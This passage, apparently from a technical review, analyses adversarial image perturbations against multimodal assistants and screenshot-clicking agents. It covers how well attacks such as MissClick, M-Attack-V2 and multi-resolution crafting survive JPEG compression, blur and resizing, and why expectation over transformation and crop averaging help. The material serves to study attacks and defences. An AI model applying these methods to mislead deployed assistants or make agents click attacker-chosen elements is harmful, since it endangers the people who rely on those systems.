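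### A much larger loss on screenshots

*MissClick* attacked OS-Atlas and UGround, two open models that read a screenshot and an instruction and output the coordinates to click. The attacker had full access to the model, so this was not a transfer attack. One version of the attack tried to make the model miss the correct button or field, and the other tried to make it click a different element that the attacker had chosen. The test sets had 1,071 and 1,123 tasks for the first goal, and 769 and 801 for the second.

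The researchers then applied either JPEG compression or a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels. The ranges below cover both models and both kinds of preprocessing.

| Attacker's goal | ASR without added step (OS-Atlas, UGround) | ASR after JPEG or blur | Attack survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss the correct element | 75.1%, 72.9% | 13.1% to 20.9% | 0.17 to 0.29 |
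| Click a chosen element | 44.9%, 62.7% | 2.3% to 4.6% | 0.04 to 0.10 |

Even these figures may overstate the attack's success on the first goal. JPEG and blur reduced the models' accuracy on clean screenshots by up to five percentage points, so some of the remaining errors were probably not caused by the perturbation.

The lower starting rates don't explain why *MissClick* lost so much more than the attacks on commercial assistants. By the bell-curve calculation, preprocessing reduced attack strength in *MissClick* by 1.4 to 1.8 for the first goal and 1.6 to 2.3 for the second. JPEG reduced it by about 0.2 for the attacks that Jia and colleagues tested, and by about 1.0 for M-Attack-V2 on Gemini 2.5, the largest drop among the three models that Zhao and colleagues tested with compressed images.

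### What could explain the difference?

The conditions of the three studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Tested models | Where the attacker computed the perturbation | Images | Attack survival after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | three commercial assistants | four CLIP encoders | photographs | 0.85 to 1.01 |
| Jia and colleagues | six commercial assistants | five open models | photographs | 0.87 to 0.94 |
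| *MissClick* | two open models that output coordinates | the tested model itself | screenshots | 0.04 to 0.29 (includes blur) |

The perturbation budget was the same in all three, so it can't explain why some attacks survived JPEG compression better than others. M-Attack-V2 coped well with compression, yet it depended much more on a large budget than the *MissClick* attack did. When *MissClick* cut the budget from 16 to 4 on a smaller set of tasks, the rate at which OS-Atlas missed the correct element fell only from 76% to 55%. The same cut reduced M-Attack-V2's success rate on Gemini 3.8 Flash from 94% to 20%. In both tests the researchers recomputed the perturbation for each budget, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a finished perturbation shrinks.

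Preprocessing might more easily disrupt attacks with more demanding goals, and two of the three studies contain some evidence for this. On GPT-4o, JPEG compression halved the rate of perfect keyword matches but barely changed results on the looser measure. In *MissClick*, attack survival was lower when the model had to click an element the attacker chose than when any miss counted as success.

But the difference in goals can't account for most of the gap. Making the model miss the correct element is easy, because any click outside that element counts, yet the attack still lost at least 71% of its success. Before any preprocessing, the attack also hit small targets about as often as large ones. It steered OS-Atlas to the chosen element in 46.8% of cases for the smallest quarter of elements and 46.2% for the largest quarter. If the need for exact coordinates made the attack fragile, small targets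 should have been harder to hit.

The most plausible explanation is that the *MissClick* perturbations fit one particular model too closely. Perturbations computed for one of the two models did poorly on the other. For the first goal, success was 17% from OS-Atlas to UGround and 39% in the other direction. For the second goal, it was 3% and 9%. Switching models reduced success about as much as compressing or blurring the image did.

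In transfer attacks on commercial assistants such as GPT-5.5, a perturbation that depends on the exact sensitivities of its surrogate models will usually fail even without added compression, so it isn't among the baseline successes. Those that succeed tolerate some mismatch between the surrogates and the target, which may also help them withstand JPEG compression. Kurakin and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their iterative perturbations were fragile.

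One comparison in *MissClick* fits this account. An older attack only pushes the model's internal representation of the screenshot away from the original. It made OS-Atlas miss 58% of the time when computed on OS-Atlas and 55% when computed on UGround. For *MissClick*'s own perturbations, the figures were 75% and 39%. The older, less specific attack was weaker on the model it was computed on but lost far less when transferred. If close fitting is the problem, the older attack should also lose less to JPEG and blur, but this explanation remains a conjecture until someone compares the two attacks under the same preprocessing.

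Spatial frequency probably matters too, though the evidence is indirect. In tests by Jia and colleagues, the median filter, which combines neighbouring pixels, weakened the attack much more than 4-bit colour, which treats each pixel separately. JPEG and blur, which weaken fine patterns, were both effective against *MissClick*. But total-variation minimisation also smooths an image, and it weakened the attack only slightly more than 4-bit colour. A direct test would separate the coarse and fine parts of the same perturbations and measure how well each works.

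The use of screenshots may explain part of the loss to JPEG, because JPEG erases more of a faint perturbation in smooth areas than in textured ones, and screenshots contain large areas of uniform colour. It does not explain why blur was just as damaging, since blur weakens a perturbation by the same factor on smooth and textured backgrounds. A JPEG quality below 75 in *MissClick* would not explain the damage from blur either.

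Random cropping during optimisation may also help attacks survive JPEG compression. M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 both use it, and both kept at least 85% of their success on Gemini after JPEG. AnyAttack, which relies on large-scale pretraining instead, lost most of its success there, but this is weak evidence because its success rate before compression is doubtful. The attacks also differ in many ways besides cropping. When Zhao and colleagues removed the averaging over several crops, M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 97% to 92% on Gemini and from 67% to 66% on Claude. They added no compression to those images, so the result doesn't show whether cropping protects against JPEG.

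### What the commercial baselines already include

A result marked "no defence" for a commercial assistant still includes everything the service does to the image. If S is the service's own pipeline and J is the JPEG step that researchers add before the upload, they measure

ASR(J, then S) / ASR(S).

This ratio can be close to 1 even when compression weakens an attack considerably. Suppose an attack would fool a model on 90 of 100 images without preprocessing, but on only 68 after the service's JPEG compression at quality 75. If a researcher compresses the images at the same quality before uploading them, the service's compression removes little more, and the success rate stays near 68%. The measured attack survival is then about 1, although the attack fools the model on 22 fewer images than it would without compression.

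Claude 3.7's near-identical rates of 67% and 68% are compatible with this possibility, but also with an attack that withstands JPEG. The experiment can't distinguish the two because Anthropic doesn't disclose whether its service recompresses uploads. The added step can also interact with the hidden ones in the opposite way, because two mild steps together can push an image below the threshold when neither would alone.

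*MissClick* ran both models itself, so no hidden service pipeline affected its baseline. This makes the loss in attack success easier to attribute to JPEG and blur, but it also means the perturbations had not had to survive any unfamiliar processing before the test.

None of these three studies added a step that shrinks the image, although shrinking is the most clearly documented change that assistants make to large photographs. Jia and colleagues used photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not resize under their published rules. The high success rates after JPEG compression therefore apply to small images. A perturbation spread over a 3000 × 2000 pixel photograph would first have to survive the photograph being shrunk to 38% of its original width on GPT-4o, or to 45% on an older Claude model.

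## How far does optimising over random transformations help?

An attacker who doesn't know how a service will preprocess an image can optimise a perturbation to work, on average, across many possible transformations. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They wanted to make objects that would fool a classifier from any camera angle, but the method also applies to resizing and cropping.

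### The average and its gradient

An ordinary attack on a classifier looks for the perturbation δ that maximises log P(y | x + δ), where P(y | x + δ) is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen answer y. EOT instead maximises

E[log P(y | t(x + δ))].

Here t is a transformation drawn at random from a range the attacker chooses, such as all shifts of up to 10 pixels, and E is the average over that range.

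The logarithm favours perturbations that work about equally well under every transformation. Suppose only two transformations are possible. A perturbation that gives the attacker's answer a probability of 50% under both has an average logarithm of −0.69. One that gives it 99% under one and 1% under the other has the same average probability but scores much worse, with an average logarithm of −2.3.

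Calculating the full average is usually impossible, so at each step the attacker draws K transformations and estimates the gradient as

ĝ = (1/K) Σ ∇ log P(y | tₖ(x + δ)),

where the sum runs over the K draws and ∇ is the gradient with respect to δ. The draws change at every step, so over hundreds of steps the perturbation meets many more transformations than K.

Many transformations, including resizing, have the form t(x) = Ax + b. If g is the model's gradient at the transformed image, the gradient at the original pixels is Aᵀg. Multiplying by Aᵀ passes each transformed pixel's gradient back to the original pixels that contributed to it, weighted by how much each contributed. If resizing removes a wave completely, Aᵀg contains none of that wave, so the attack uses none of its perturbation budget on it.

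Random shifts have a similar effect. Suppose a picture is equally likely to land 0, 1, 2 or 3 pixels to the right of its usual place on the patch grid. In the simple model used earlier for shifted waves, an optimally placed wave with a period of 32 pixels keeps 98% of its effect on average. One with a period of 8 pixels keeps 65%, and those with periods of 4 and 2 pixels keep none. The gradients for these two shortest waves cancel in the average, so the perturbation becomes coarser even if the attacker doesn't consider frequencies.

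### A turtle that looks like a rifle

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on Inception v3 with full access to its gradients, so any failures came from the transformations rather than a mismatch between models. They perturbed 1,000 photographs, each towards a randomly chosen wrong label, and tested each one under 1,000 new random transformations. These rescaled the picture to between 90% and 140% of its original size, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees, moved it, changed its brightness slightly and added noise.

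They then perturbed the surface colours of ten virtual objects, targeting 20 wrong labels for each object, and viewed the results from random positions. Finally, they 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each while moving around it. For the printed objects, the random transformations also simulated lighting, camera noise and the printer's colour errors.

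| Test | Unperturbed version classified correctly | Perturbed version classified correctly | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 70.0% | 0.9% | 96.4% |
| Virtual objects | 68.8% | 1.1% | 83.4% |
| Printed turtle | 100% | 2% | 82% |
| Printed baseball | 100% | 10% | 59% |

Many of the other wrong labels for the turtle were close to the intended "rifle", often "revolver" or "holster".

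The printed objects suggest that an attacker can succeed with only a rough model of the real transformations. However, the attack balanced success against a penalty for visible colour differences instead of keeping to a fixed budget such as ε = 16. By the paper's measure, the average difference per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the virtual objects than for the photographs, and Athalye and colleagues note that some of their perturbations are noticeable. They compare their results with unperturbed images, not with ordinary perturbations under the same transformations, so the results don't show how much EOT itself helps.

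### Why random preprocessing failed as a defence

Some defences apply a random transformation to each image before it reaches the classifier. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* proposed random resizing and padding. The idea was that an attacker couldn't prepare for a transformation chosen after the upload. But an attacker who knows the range of transformations can sample from it too, and optimise the perturbation for its average effect across the samples.

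Other defences include a step such as rounding, which gives the attacker no useful gradient. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value where it was, so the calculated gradient is zero, even though larger changes still get through. The attacker can avoid this by running the real transformation forwards to see what the model receives, then working backwards as if the transformation had changed nothing:

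∇ log P(y | t(x + δ)) ≈ ∇ log P(y | z), evaluated at z = t(x + δ).

This approximation is reasonable because useful preprocessing barely changes how the picture looks. For JPEG, it works better in textured areas than in smooth ones, because faint changes in textured areas survive on average.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) bypassed all five of Guo and colleagues' transformations. It applied EOT to random cropping and rescaling, used gradient approximation for JPEG and bit-depth reduction, and combined the two for transformations that were both random and non-differentiable.

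Those attackers had access to the classifier itself. An attacker facing a closed assistant can average over random sizes on a surrogate model, but the surrogate will still differ from the assistant's model. Random resizing might therefore make ready-made perturbations less successful but offer little protection against an attacker who expects it. The three studies in the previous section didn't test this.

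Randomness can also help an attacker who can upload the same image repeatedly. If a perturbation works at 30% of the possible sizes and the service picks a size at random each time, five uploads give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). With a fixed size, later uploads would mostly repeat the first result. Repeated uploading isn't an option for an attacker who has only one chance, for example because another person's assistant will read the image.

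A provider that randomly transformed images would also lose some accuracy on ordinary ones. Inception v3 classifies 78.0% of images correctly on the standard ImageNet test, but only 70.0% of Athalye and colleagues' unperturbed photographs after random transformation. The two figures come from different sets of images, and random resizing alone should reduce accuracy less than a mixture that includes rotation and noise. The attack succeeded 96.4% of the time under the same transformations, so they gave little protection against an attacker with access to the model.

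A narrower range of sizes would damage ordinary images less, but an attacker could cover it more easily. Random resizing would also complicate work for developers who use the published size rules to locate objects in a picture. None of the image guides from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google mentions it.

### Random resizing as a remedy for overfitting

Random resizing and padding soon became a standard part of attacks. Input diversity, a 2019 technique, randomly resizes and pads the image at each optimisation step. The calculation is almost the same as in EOT, but the target doesn't have to resize images at random.

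Optimising over random transformations is meant to stop the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely. A surrogate's gradient reflects both features that other models also use and sensitivities specific to that surrogate, such as to where an edge falls on its grid. Changing the image's size and position changes many of these specific sensitivities but leaves its content nearly the same. Averaging over such changes should therefore favour patterns that also work on other models.

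*The Scissors Effect* computed perturbations on ResNet-50 at ε = 16 and tested them on four other image classifiers, counting any wrong answer as a success. Optimising over random resizing and padding raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6%, with gains of 13 to 16 percentage points on each classifier.

The paper also cites the original tests of input diversity, in which success on the surrogate fell as success on other models rose. We would expect this if the technique reduces overfitting. An attacker using EOT against a known model would have no reason to accept lower success on that model unless the model's own preprocessing required it.

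### M-Attack takes one sample at a time

M-Attack applies the same idea to its CLIP surrogates. At each step, it takes a random crop covering between half and all of the perturbed image, enlarges the crop to the original size and moves its vector closer to the vector of the goal image, which it may also crop. In the notation of EOT, it maximises

E[cos(f(t(x + δ)), f(s(x_goal)))],

where f is the surrogate, t and s are random crops of the two images, and cos measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction. M-Attack estimates this average from one pair of crops per step, so K = 1.

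Li and colleagues found evidence that the crops reduce overfitting to the surrogates. Matching the whole perturbed image to the whole goal image produced the greatest similarity between the two, as measured by the surrogates, but the lowest success rate on the assistants.

Cropping also concentrates the useful part of the perturbation near the middle of the picture. A square crop with half the area of a square image has sides 71% as long, so wherever it falls, it includes the central 41% of the image's width and height. The optimiser therefore uses those pixels at every step but seldom uses the corners. This could help the perturbation survive if a service later crops the edges, although Li and colleagues chose the method to add detail related to the goal image, not for this purpose.

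### Why overlapping crops pull in different directions

Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack's gradient changes almost completely from one step to the next. They kept the goal image fixed, drew two random crops of the perturbed image and compared the gradients in the area that both crops covered. They measured overlap as the shared area divided by the total area of the two crops. When the overlap was below 0.8, the gradients' cosine similarity was under 0.1, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. In M-Attack itself, where the goal crop also varies, similarity between successive steps was close to 0.

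The patch grid explains much of this. Each crop regroups the pixels into different patches, and the change spreads through the encoder as the patches influence one another. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients of ResNet-50, which has no patch grid, stayed consistent between crops that shared large areas.

Cropping the perturbed image changes what the encoder receives, while cropping the goal image changes the target the attack optimises towards. One goal crop might show a dog's face and the next might show mostly grass.

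Nearly orthogonal gradients can still contain a common signal. Zhao and colleagues write each crop's gradient as

g = μ + ξ,

where μ is the average over all crops and ξ is the part specific to one crop. Let σ² be the average squared length of ξ. If two crops have independent errors, their gradients' similarity is roughly

|μ|² / (|μ|² + σ²).

A similarity of 0.025 would mean σ² is 39 times |μ|². Averaging ten independent crops would cut the error to 3.9 times |μ|² and raise the similarity between successive averages to about 0.20.

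M-Attack-V2 averages ten crops per step by default, and the measured similarity between its steps was around 0.2. Simple averaging could therefore explain the improvement, although M-Attack-V2 also changes its handling of the goal image.

The error also matters because M-Attack uses only the sign of the gradient, moving each colour value up or down by a fixed amount. If the errors follow a bell curve and affect all colour values equally, a single crop in this example would give the correct sign for about 56% of values, and an average of ten crops would do so for about 69%.

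### How much averaging can remove

For K crops, Zhao and colleagues give this limit on the variance of the average gradient:

variance ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K)ρσ².

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of different crops. The formula comes from squaring the sum of K errors, which gives K terms that average σ² and K(K − 1) cross terms that the paper assumes average at most ρσ². Dividing by K² then gives the square of the average error.

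| Crops per step | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.28σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.21σ² |

With K = 1 there is only one crop, so the correlation between crops has no effect. With K = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the variance of the average is (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2)σ² = 0.28σ². Further crops help much less, because the variance cannot fall below 0.2σ².

The value ρ = 0.2 is only an illustration. If the attacker draws every crop independently and keeps the goal fixed, the cross terms should average to zero, because anything the crops have in common is part of μ. The variance is then exactly σ²/K. Errors can be correlated when all the crops in a step share another random choice, such as the same crop of the goal image. If the goal crop shows mostly grass, every gradient in the step will point towards grass, and averaging more views of the perturbed image won't correct this.

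M-Attack-V2 therefore also makes the goal more stable. It keeps the goal image almost whole and adds a few similar pictures as extra goals, which Zhao and colleagues call auxiliary targets. It also uses momentum, a running average of gradients from earlier steps, to smooth out the differences between crops, but the older gradients become less accurate as the perturbation changes.

### What the ablation supports

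At ε = 16, M-Attack-V2 raised the success rate from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with M-Attack. The two methods use different sets of surrogates, so averaging can't take all the credit. Zhao and colleagues also ran an ablation, in which they removed parts of M-Attack-V2 and kept its surrogates:

| Version | ASR on GPT-6 Luna | ASR on GPT-6 Astra |
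|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 58% | 68% |
| Without averaging over crops | 44% | 57% |
| Without averaging or auxiliary targets | 32% | 49% |
| Without momentum | 46% | 70% |

Averaging over crops helped on both models. Removing both the averaging and the auxiliary targets worsened results more than removing the averaging alone. Momentum helped on Luna but made no clear difference on Astra.

The sizes of these effects are less certain, because the complete method scored differently in the paper's main comparison and in its ablation. On GPT-6 Luna, it scored 76% in the main comparison, 18 points higher than in the ablation, which is a larger difference than the 14 points lost by removing the averaging. On GPT-6 Astra, its two scores differ by 8 points, and removing the averaging lowered the score by 11.

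Using more crops gave modest gains on the harder targets. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number from 5 to 40 per step, success rose from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol. If the errors were independent, this would have cut the variance by a factor of eight. Most of the failures that remained at 40 crops were probably caused by something other than variation between crops.

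Averaging over several crops takes more computation per step. M-Attack-V2 had a higher success rate after 100 steps than M-Attack had after 500, but at ten crops per step it had processed 1,000 crops of the perturbed image, compared with M-Attack's 500. The extra time can be small because modern graphics processors handle several crops at once. With two crops per step, M-Attack-V2 took 24 seconds per image, compared with 22 for M-Attack.

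### When random resizing makes an attack weaker

*The Scissors Effect* found that the benefit of input diversity depends on how the surrogate was trained. It compared ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones, which are trained on perturbed images and so resist small changes better. Across the same four targets, random resizing and padding raised the average success of perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 by 14.6 percentage points, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% for those made on one adversarially trained ResNet-50.

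The researchers also compared six versions of ResNet-50 that differed in the budget of the perturbations used in training. This table shows how often perturbations computed on each version fooled Swin-B, another image classifier:

| ε during the surrogate's training | Without input diversity | With input diversity | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 |
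| 0.5 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 |
| 1 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 |
| 2 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
| 4 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 |
| 8 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 |

Light adversarial training of the surrogate helped far more than input diversity did. Against a different target, ViT-B, input diversity made almost no difference for surrogates trained at 0.5 and 1, and clearly harmed the attack only at 2 and above. The training strength at which input diversity becomes harmful therefore varies with the target.

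According to the paper, resizing biases the attack by changing the direction of every surrogate's gradient. For an ordinary surrogate, averaging over resizes also removes a lot of noise from the gradient. An adversarially trained surrogate usually has a smooth gradient already, so averaging introduces the bias with almost no benefit.

Measurements mostly support this. When the researchers averaged the gradients from 20 randomly transformed copies of an image, the variance fell to about 6% of a single gradient's variance on the original image for the ordinary ResNet-50, but rose to 138% for the adversarially trained one. Averaging changed the gradient's direction by about the same amount for both. Shrinking or enlarging the image also harmed the adversarially trained surrogates about four times as much as shifting it did.

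One surrogate, the version trained at ε = 8, doesn't fit this pattern. Its gradient was noisy, and averaging reduced the variance to about 3%, so input diversity should have helped, but it lowered the success rate by 6.6 points. The researchers say their two measurements don't explain this result.

This probably isn't a problem for M-Attack's usual surrogates. The researchers measured how similar a model's gradient remained after tiny random changes to the image. The average similarity was 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50, 0.72 for CLIP and 0.98 for the adversarially trained model. CLIP's gradient is therefore noisy enough that averaging should help, which agrees with the results for M-Attack-V2. But the researchers didn't compute attacks on CLIP. Their main tests also used one surrogate at a time, attacked classifiers instead of assistants, and counted any wrong answer as a success.

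The size of the effect also varies between datasets. On CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs, input diversity changed the attack success rate by no more than 1.5 percentage points at its usual setting.

### The price of covering more transformations

EOT divides a limited budget among all the transformations in the chosen range. Suppose the attacker prepares for n pipelines that are equally important, and the model's sensitivities after any two of them have a similarity of c. For a perturbation of fixed root-mean-square size, the best compromise has

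√[(1 + (n − 1)c)/n]

of the effect on each pipeline that a perturbation made for that pipeline alone would have. With four pipelines and c = 0.5, it keeps 79% of the effect. With c = 0, it keeps half. Adding more pipelines brings the share down towards √c, so an attacker can cover many similar pipelines at little extra cost, but very different ones compete for the same pixels.

The same problem appears in the results for small CIFAR-10 photographs. Input diversity lowered the success of four ordinary surrogates by an average of 0.7 points when it resized images to 90% of their original width, and by 6.9 points when it resized them to 60%. In the extreme case, as Athalye and colleagues point out, no perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

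Even when EOT samples a wide range of transformations, it offers no guarantee if the service applies one outside that range. Perturbations sometimes survive transformations that weren't sampled. For example, M-Attack-V2 kept most of its success after JPEG compression, although its random crops involve no compression.

M-Attack's crops also never shrink the image. Each square crop covers between half and all of the image's area and is enlarged back to full size, so the surrogates receive the perturbation at 100% to 141% of its original width. This suits a small test image but not a large photograph that the service will shrink, because the optimisation could put much of the perturbation into detail too fine to reach the encoder intact.

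## How far does building the perturbation at several resolutions help?

An attacker can also build broad patterns into the perturbation from the start. In multi-resolution crafting, the perturbation is the sum of several layers, from a very coarse one with a handful of values to a full-size one with a value for every pixel. The attacker enlarges the smaller layers to the size of the image and optimises all the layers at once.

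Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, used this method against four commercial assistants. The paper is mainly about a defence, a classifier that processes several reduced and noisy copies of each image together. The attack adapts the same idea by building the perturbation at several resolutions.

### A sum of grids

If P_r is a grid of r × r values for each colour and U enlarges a grid to the size of the image, the perturbation is

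δ = Σ U(P_r),

where the sum runs over the chosen grid sizes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used every size from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224. That gives the attacker about 11 million numbers to adjust, although the finished perturbation has only about 150,000 colour values.

For example, an image of 8 × 8 pixels might have grids of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8, each enlarged by copying its values. Neighbouring values alternate between −2 and +2 in the 4 × 4 grid, and between +1 and −1 in the 8 × 8 grid. The table shows how the layers behave at the top-left pixel as the service shrinks the image by averaging blocks of pixels.

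| Grid | Pixels covered by one value | At full size | Shrunk to 4 × 4 | Shrunk to 2 × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 16 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| 4 × 4 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 8 × 8 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | +3 | +2 | +4 |

Each layer survives until the image has fewer pixels than the layer has values, because until then resizing averages only equal perturbation values. On the 3000 × 2000 photograph, the cells of a 224-column grid are about 13 pixels wide. GPT-4o's documented resizing shrinks them to about 5 pixels, so nearly all of that layer should reach the encoder.

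The layers share one perturbation budget, so coarse patterns take up budget that fine ones could have used. With ε = 8, for example, if a coarse layer raises a whole region by 8, the finer layers cannot raise any pixel there further, although they can still lower some.

### Why the result looks like something

The full-size grid could produce any perturbation by itself, so the coarse grids add no new possibilities. They change which perturbation the optimisation finds. A coarse value affects many pixels, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients of all those pixels. If g is the gradient at the pixels, one step of size η changes the perturbation by

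η Σ U_r U_rᵀ g,

where U_rᵀ adds up the pixels that each value of grid r covers.

In the 8 × 8 example, suppose the gradient has size 1 at every pixel. If it has the same sign throughout each 4 × 4 block, each pixel moves by 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 times η. If the sign alternates from pixel to pixel, the sums over the coarser cells cancel and each pixel moves by only η. Broad patterns therefore grow up to 21 times as fast as the finest ones. This ratio would fall to about 3 to 1 in an attack that uses only the sign of each gradient, as M-Attack does.

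The same reasoning predicts how strong each layer becomes. A value in grid r covers (224/r)² pixels. If the gradients of those pixels are roughly random, their sum grows in proportion to 224/r, the square root of the number of pixels. The values in each grid should therefore be proportional to 1/r, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan report approximately this scaling.

Natural images also contain much more broad variation than fine detail. The strength of a wave, measured as its squared height, falls roughly as 1/f², where f is its frequency. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, found the same pattern in pictures they made with the layered form. The grids alone may account for much of this. A wave that repeats k times across the image appears only in grids with at least 2k columns. Adding up the contributions from those grids gives a height roughly proportional to 1/k, and so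 a strength roughly proportional to 1/k². A natural-looking spectrum is therefore weak evidence that the optimisation has found natural-looking content.

But the pictures do contain recognisable objects. Fort and Whitaker started with no photograph and optimised the layers until CLIP's vector for the image matched its vector for a caption. This produced volcanoes, city streets and national flags, without any training to generate images. They had no perturbation budget to respect, and used the formula

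I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ U(P_r)),

where tanh keeps every colour value between 0 and 1.

Fort and Whitaker's explanation is that CLIP's encoder reduces about 150,000 colour values to 512 numbers, so a huge number of images share nearly the same vector, including some that look like what the caption describes and many that look like noise. Ordinary optimisation over pixels tends to find the noise, while optimising layers at several resolutions steers the search towards images with structure at every scale. They acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why this works so well. The method also produced poor pictures with some CLIP models for no obvious reason.

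The layers didn't achieve this alone. Both papers also shifted the image at random and added random noise during optimisation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan show the effect of adding these elements one at a time, using a caption about the University of Cambridge:

- A single full-size grid produced noise.
- Adding random noise to the optimisation gave hints of structure.
- Adding random shifts produced recognisable buildings.
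- Adding all the coarser grids produced a coherent picture.

The comparison is visual, with no scores. The grids were added last, so it doesn't show how well they work without the shifts and noise, though Fort and Whitaker write that neither the grids nor these random changes are sufficient alone. Random shifts also favour coarse patterns, so the two methods have partly the same effect.

### Two pictures and four assistants

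Fort and Lakshminarayanan computed the perturbations for their tests on assistants with OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They changed a photograph of a sea turtle to match the text "a cannon", using five perturbation budgets from 20 to 100, and asked each assistant what was in the image.

| ε | GPT-4 | Bing Copilot | Claude 3 | Gemini Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | turtle | turtle | turtle | turtle |
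| 30 | cannon | cannon | cannon | turtle |
| 40 | cannon | cannon | cannon | turtle |
| 70 | cannon | cannon | cannon | cannon fired by a turtle |
| 100 | cannon | cannon | cannon | cannon |

The second photograph showed Stephen Hawking, and the goal was a frame from the music video for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up".

| ε | GPT-4 | Bing Copilot | Claude 3 | Gemini Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
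| 20 | Hawking | person on a bench | man in a wheelchair | refused |
| 30 | the music video | seated person singing | young man singing | refused |
| 40 | the music video | person with an instrument | young man, 1980s pop | refused |
| 70 | the music video | two people indoors | 1980s music video | refused |
| 100 | singer, possibly Astley | person singing | 1980s music video | refused |

Gemini also refused to describe the original photograph of Hawking, probably because it showed a face, so its refusals don't show whether the perturbation worked. The paper's tables name the Claude 3 model tested as Opus, but their captions name it as Sonnet.

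These results show that a layered perturbation can transfer to closed assistants, but they come from only two source photographs, with one reported answer from each assistant per image. At ε = 20, the smallest budget tested, no assistant reported the cannon or the singer. Current attacks usually use budgets of 16 or less. A budget of 30 allows each colour value to change by 12% of the full range, and a budget of 100 allows 39%.

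Fort and Lakshminarayanan conclude that the layered form helps perturbations transfer between models. They didn't send the assistants ordinary perturbations made with the same models and budgets, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the layers from that of the random shifts, the noise or the large budgets. They also didn't resize or compress the finished images to see how much of the perturbation survived. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* adds no new attack tests.

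### The missing test on current assistants

No published study appears to have tested perturbations built at several resolutions on the assistants of 2025 or 2026, or to have measured how much this technique helps by comparing otherwise identical attacks with and without it.

The closest experiment varies the resolution of the goal image rather than that of the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that first aims at a version of the goal image reduced to 56 × 56 pixels and enlarged again, then at a 112 × 112 version, and finally at the full 224 × 224 image. This order is meant to fix the general layout before the details. The perturbation remains a single full-size grid and can contain detail as fine as the budget allows.

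Wang and colleagues removed only this schedule from the attack. They tested on 100 image pairs with ε = 16 and counted a similarity score above 0.5 as a success. The last column gives the complete attack's success rate on their main set of 1,000 pairs.

| Target model | With the schedule | Without it | Complete attack, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92% | 88% | 86.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 94% | 93% | 88.6% |
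| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 68% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 76% | 70% | 70.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 76% | 69% | 69.2% |
| Mean | 81.4% | 77.6% | 75.0% |

The schedule helped on every model, by 3.8 points on average. The choice of image pairs had a larger effect, since the complete attack scored 6.4 points lower on the larger set. The attacks with and without the schedule presumably used the same 100 pairs, so the comparison between them is more reliable than that difference suggests, but the one-point gain on GPT-5.4 could easily be chance. Removing a different part of the attack, which matches features from the surrogates' middle layers, lowered the mean by 18.6 points.

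Recent attacks also succeed without building the perturbation at several resolutions. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) optimised ordinary perturbations on several CLIP models, with random changes to the image at each step. At ε = 8, these perturbations made assistants say that genuine photographs of eight historical events were fake. Averaged over five attempts per image, the attack worked 37.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 67.5% on GPT-5.4 and 97.5% on Grok 4.2.

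These perturbations worked at less than half the budget at which the layered ones had failed two years earlier, so an attacker doesn't need the layers. The comparison doesn't show that layering hurts, because the surrogates, goals and assistants were all different. Zhang and colleagues add that attacks on CLIP tend to produce some visible features anyway, which may partly explain why they transfer so well. If so, ordinary optimisation with random transformations already finds some of the structure that the layers are meant to encourage.

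### Changing the form or changing the objective

EOT changes the attacker's objective, while multi-resolution crafting changes which numbers the attacker adjusts. The two fit together in one formula:

maximise E[score(t(x + Σ U(P_r)))],

where t is a random transformation and score measures how well the image matches the attacker's goal. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined them in this way, with random shifts and noise as the transformations.

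The methods fail in different circumstances. EOT adapts to the transformations that the attacker samples, and may leave fine detail in place if none of them removes it. The layered form favours coarse patterns whatever the service does, but it excludes fine ones only if the attacker leaves out the finest grids. Leaving them out sacrifices detail that a service like GPT-6 Astra's, which keeps most photographs at full size, would have passed to the encoder.

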